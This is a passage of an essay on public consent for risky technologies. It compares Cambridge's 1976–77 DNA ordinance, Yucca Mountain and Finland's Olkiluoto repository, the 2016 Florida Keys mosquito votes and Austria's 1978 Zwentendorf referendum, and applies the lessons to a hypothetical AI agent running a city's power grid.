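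In December 1976 they agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under the federal guidelines, with some extra rules. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant Molecule Technology* made these conditions law in 1977. Each institution had to write a manual of its procedures and train all laboratory staff to prevent accidents. A new city committee would review and certify the research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* reports that councillors argued most fiercely about who should pay for the committee. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, estimated its expenses at $11,000 to $24,000 a year. Vellucci had been the most prominent opponent of the research in city politics, but he voted for the ordinance.

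The Harvard Crimson reported that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two biologists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board. Their shared praise is better evidence of careful work than the board's unanimous verdict, which is more simply explained by the advantages of the scientists who favoured the research. According to Cambridge Day, those scientists presented their case more skilfully and had the existing data on their side. A board can't easily tell a good argument from a well-presented one when the important evidence doesn't exist yet.

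The research proved safer than many people had feared, including in cities that had no board like Cambridge's, so Cambridge's good record doesn't show that the residents prevented an accident. The residents did add a local body that could inspect and refuse. The federal guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, whereas the ordinance covered everyone in the city. This wider coverage became important when companies wanted to manufacture products with the technique. McKibben (1980) reports in *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA* that the council revived the board to study the question.

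Councillors extended the rules in 1981, including a requirement that laboratories stay completely free of rodents and insects. Daniel Hayes, a layman who had chaired the residents' board, told them that nobody could get rid of every insect, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. They adopted the requirement anyway.

The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) shows that the city kept its committee and updated the text. When the federal definitions change, the city's health commissioner has sixty days to act, after which the changes take effect in Cambridge automatically. A city could treat updates to an AI agent the same way, although an urgent repair might be needed sooner and examining a new language model might take longer.

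### Nuclear waste in Nevada and Finland

Used nuclear fuel remains dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries with reactors plan to bury it deep underground. In 1982 Congress set up a multi-stage search for an American site, so that no community would feel politicians had singled it out. Five years later, Congress abandoned that search and designated Yucca Mountain in Nevada, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Developments Relating to Nuclear Waste Storage and Disposal*.

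Nevada argued that the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site was unsafe because of possible earthquakes, volcanic activity and seeping water. The Department of Energy thought the evidence so far favoured the site. PBS NewsHour's *Bush Approves Yucca Nuclear Waste Site* (2002) reported that the department had spent 12 years and $6.8 billion on studies by the time President George W. Bush approved the site in February 2002. The law let the state object but let Congress override the objection. According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), Governor Kenny Guinn sent his objection on 8 April, both houses voted to approve the site, and Bush signed their resolution on 23 July, 106 days after the objection.

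The department applied for a licence in June 2008, then moved to withdraw the application in March 2010. By then Harry Reid of Nevada was Senate majority leader, so the state had regained through politics much of the power that Congress had overridden in 2002. Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn’t* (2026), a blog post, puts total spending on the site at nearly $15 billion. Yucca Mountain has never held used fuel, but federal law still names it as the only permitted site.

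The fuel is still at the power plants. In a 2021 report, the congressional auditor, GAO, counted about 86,000 tonnes at 75 plants, growing by 2,000 a year. The government had promised in contracts to start collecting it by 1998, so it has to compensate the companies that store it. Payments had reached $8.6 billion by 2020, and Morgan Lewis' *US Spent Fuel Storage Liability Increases While Other Countries Develop Geologic Repositories* (2024) cites an official estimate of $37.6 billion to $44.5 billion still to come. Congress's decision to override Nevada can't have caused all of this, because the government missed its deadline four years before Guinn's veto. Even a willing state might not have had a repository ready by 1998.

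Under a 1987 Finnish law, the government could not approve a nuclear-waste site unless the municipality agreed. Posiva, owned by the country's two nuclear power companies, studied several places and chose Olkiluoto, in the municipality of Eurajoki. The local council voted 20 to 7 in favour in January 2000, and parliament endorsed the decision the next year. World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026) reports that the government granted the world's first operating licence for a used-fuel repository in October 2026. The repository may take up to 6,500 tonnes and should stay open until the 2120s. Posiva can't start until the nuclear regulator has made a final inspection, and it has not announced a date.

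Posiva hasn't disclosed what the project has cost. ABC Color's *Finlandia autoriza la apertura del primer almacén permanente de residuos nucleares* (2026) gives an estimate of about a billion euros. This is far less than the Americans spent on Yucca Mountain, but they planned to bury nearly eleven times as much waste.

It is tempting to conclude that Finland succeeded because the municipality could refuse. But there were other differences:

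- *Geology.* Posiva says it chose the site because the bedrock is stable and lets very little water through. At Yucca Mountain, the state and the federal government were still arguing about the rock when Congress voted.
- *Familiarity.* Eurajoki already had a nuclear power station, and many residents knew someone who worked there. Nevada had no nuclear power stations, and had already put up with decades of nuclear weapons tests.
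- *Money.* Nuclear facilities pay Eurajoki a lot of property tax. Posiva also agreed to lease an old manor house from the municipality, which helped to pay for a new home for elderly people.
- *Trust.* Finns generally have more confidence in their government and regulators than Americans do. Posiva's chief executive himself credited the stability of Finnish society.

The veto may still matter even if these explanations are right. Officials who can't impose a site have a reason to look for good rock, offer fair terms and keep their promises. A veto may also increase trust, because letting a company drill test holes is less risky for residents who know they can still say no. But a town that doesn't trust the regulator and gets nothing from the project would probably just use its veto.

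Eurajoki's council stood to gain tax revenue by agreeing, but its consent still seems to have been voluntary, because the municipality already had a good income from the power station and could have refused without financial ruin. A poor town with no other employer would have found it harder to refuse.

It also matters which government gets the veto. C3 News Magazine, which supports nuclear power, points out that politicians and residents in Nye County, where Yucca Mountain is, have consistently backed the repository. If the law had given the county the veto, as Finland gave it to the municipality, Yucca Mountain might have counted as a success for local consent. Most Nevadans live in and around Las Vegas, about 100 miles away, and would have borne some of the risk from transporting the waste without having a veto.

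The American government is now trying something closer to the Finnish method. It invited states to apply for "campuses" that would house nuclear waste alongside new industry. The Pahrump Valley Times' *‘Yucca Mountain is dead’* reports that 26 states applied and that the Department of Energy reached preliminary agreements with five of them in the summer of 2026. The department says Congress would have to change the law that permits only Yucca Mountain.

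A governor's support for a project doesn't guarantee local support. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *America’s Nuclear Waste Impasse*, West Virginia proposed a quarry near Harpers Ferry as a nuclear waste site, and residents found out only after the state had submitted the proposal. They objected, and the governor withdrew the state from consideration.

### One question, two electorates

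In 2016 the British company Oxitec wanted to release genetically modified mosquitoes in Key Haven, a neighbourhood of about 1,000 people near Key West in Florida. It planned to release only males, which don't bite. Their offspring would inherit a fatal gene and die young, so the number of mosquitoes that spread diseases such as Zika should fall.

On 8 November 2016 the local mosquito control district put the trial to two votes. Florida Politics' *Key Haven residents vote against mosquito test* gives the results:

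| Electorate | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key Haven | 224 | 419 | 35% |
| Monroe County, which includes the Florida Keys | 23,218 | 16,912 | 58% |

Both counts were correct. Key Haven's 643 votes were less than 2 per cent of the county's, so even strong opposition there could hardly affect the county result. The all-affected principle doesn't settle which vote should have counted, because mosquitoes and the diseases they carry affected the whole county, while the trial mainly affected Key Haven.

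Different interests probably explain much of the split. Someone 50 miles away could vote for a promising experiment without living near it. But Phil Goodman, who chaired the mosquito control board, thought Key Haven's voters had received bad information about safety (Medical Xpress' *Florida Keys split on using genetically engineered mosquitoes to fight Zika* (2016)). People near a proposed trial hear more from campaigners on both sides, but they also have more reason to study the details.

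The ballot's wording may have helped the Yes side. According to ContagionLive's *Election Results Show Split on Using GMO-mosquitoes in Florida*, the ballot asked about a trial "to suppress an invasive mosquito that carries mosquito-borne diseases", which describes the purpose favourably and mentions no risk. The same article notes that a few days before the vote, all the Zika caught locally in Florida was in the Miami area. Key Haven's residents may therefore have weighed an unfamiliar experiment against a disease nobody nearby was catching.

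The votes were advisory, but most board members had said they would respect them. The board did not hold the trial in Key Haven. In 2020 it approved a newer type of Oxitec mosquito, and the first releases took place in 2021 on other islands in the Keys, which did not hold their own votes. The district could cite the county's approval in 2016, but many who voted for it had probably pictured a trial in Key Haven.

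A grid operator could get the same split. Most of the city might approve an agent that cuts power to the riverside district first, while residents of that district voted against it. If the operator then moved the first cuts to the hill district, it would respect the riverside vote but impose the cuts on people who had never voted on losing power first.

### A finished reactor that never opened

Austria began building a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, in 1970. Meadows (1987) reports that it was meant to be the first of six and had cost 8 billion schillings when it was completed in 1978. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum on it that June. *Austria’s 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power*, an account by the anti-nuclear group PLAGE, reports that by then the plant had all its permits and the money already spent was the main argument for starting it.

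In Austria's referendum of 5 November 1978, 1,576,839 people voted to open the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant and 1,606,308 voted against (figures from the plant's *The Year 1978*). If 14,735 No voters had voted Yes instead, Austria would have opened the plant. Turnout was 64 per cent.

The margin was so small that almost any influence could have decided the result. Concern about nuclear safety was certainly one influence, and party politics was another. An election was due within months and Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost the referendum, so some opposition supporters had a reason to vote No whatever they thought of reactors. *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a paper from the polling company GfK, calls the outcome a surprise. Kreisky stayed in office and increased his majority the next May.

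Parliament banned nuclear power in December 1978. Kreisky and his successors still explored ways of opening the Zwentendorf plant until the Chernobyl disaster ended those plans in 1986, according to the House of Austrian History. The owners had already decided in 1985 to wind up the company. The plant's *After the Referendum* puts the total cost, including years of maintenance, at 14 billion schillings, or about a billion euros.

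A No vote in 1970 would have saved most of this money, but people might well have voted Yes then. An environmentalist told Meadows that when construction began, "we didn't know anything". Public debate grew during construction, so the late vote was much better informed, though also much more expensive.

The sunk cost also made the question less fair. The 8 billion schillings were gone whichever way people voted, and should have mattered only because they had paid for a plant that could produce electricity cheaply. But voters who dislike waste may find such spending hard to ignore. An operator would put residents under similar pressure if it asked them about its AI agent after installing it, retraining the control room staff and signing a long contract.

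### The price of waiting and whether the answer held

Regulatory review delayed Finland's spent nuclear fuel repository more than public consent did, although critics often assume that asking people is what makes projects slow. Eurajoki's council gave its answer about eight months after Posiva applied for approval in principle. The regulator took more than four years to review the application for an operating licence and finished over two and a half years after its original deadline.

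The Dutch Senate's objection delayed the smart-meter law by about 22 months. If the benefits were between 100 million and 2 billion euros, spread evenly over 50 years, the delay cost roughly 4 million to 75 million euros. Even the higher figure is about 10 euros per household, which seems a reasonable price for removing a prison sentence and a great deal of surveillance. This calculation is crude, and the benefits might have been larger than the speaker in the Senate thought.

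Delay can do more harm when a technology protects people's health. In 2020, Key Largo, also in the Florida Keys, had an outbreak of dengue, another disease that these mosquitoes carry. A small trial at the other end of the island chain would hardly have prevented it, but an earlier trial could have shown sooner whether the method worked. Austria burned coal to replace some of the electricity that Zwentendorf would have produced, including at a new power station a few miles away. Coal smoke harms people who breathe it, and supporters of the reactor could fairly count that against the referendum.

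The delay would also do harm in the invented example, where the agent cuts citywide blackouts from one every 20 years to one every 50. Waiting 22 months would add about 5.5 percentage points to the chance that the residents suffer one. That is a serious increase in risk if the estimates are right, but an operator that wants to avoid it can start asking the public while engineers are still testing the agent.

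Most of the public's decisions lasted. Cambridge still had its ordinance 45 years later, and Austria wrote its ban on nuclear power into the constitution in 1999. By contrast, Congress overrode Nevada in 2002, and the project stopped eight years later. The usual explanation is that people stop fighting a decision once they have had a fair say in it. Luck also played a part. If Cambridge had suffered a serious laboratory accident in 1978, the council might have banned the research, and without Chernobyl a later Austrian government might have opened Zwentendorf.

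A public decision can last without being a good one. Austria's ban on nuclear power has lasted almost half a century, but in that time the country has imported electricity from neighbours with nuclear reactors. An accident at one of those reactors could affect Austrians, who have no vote on them.
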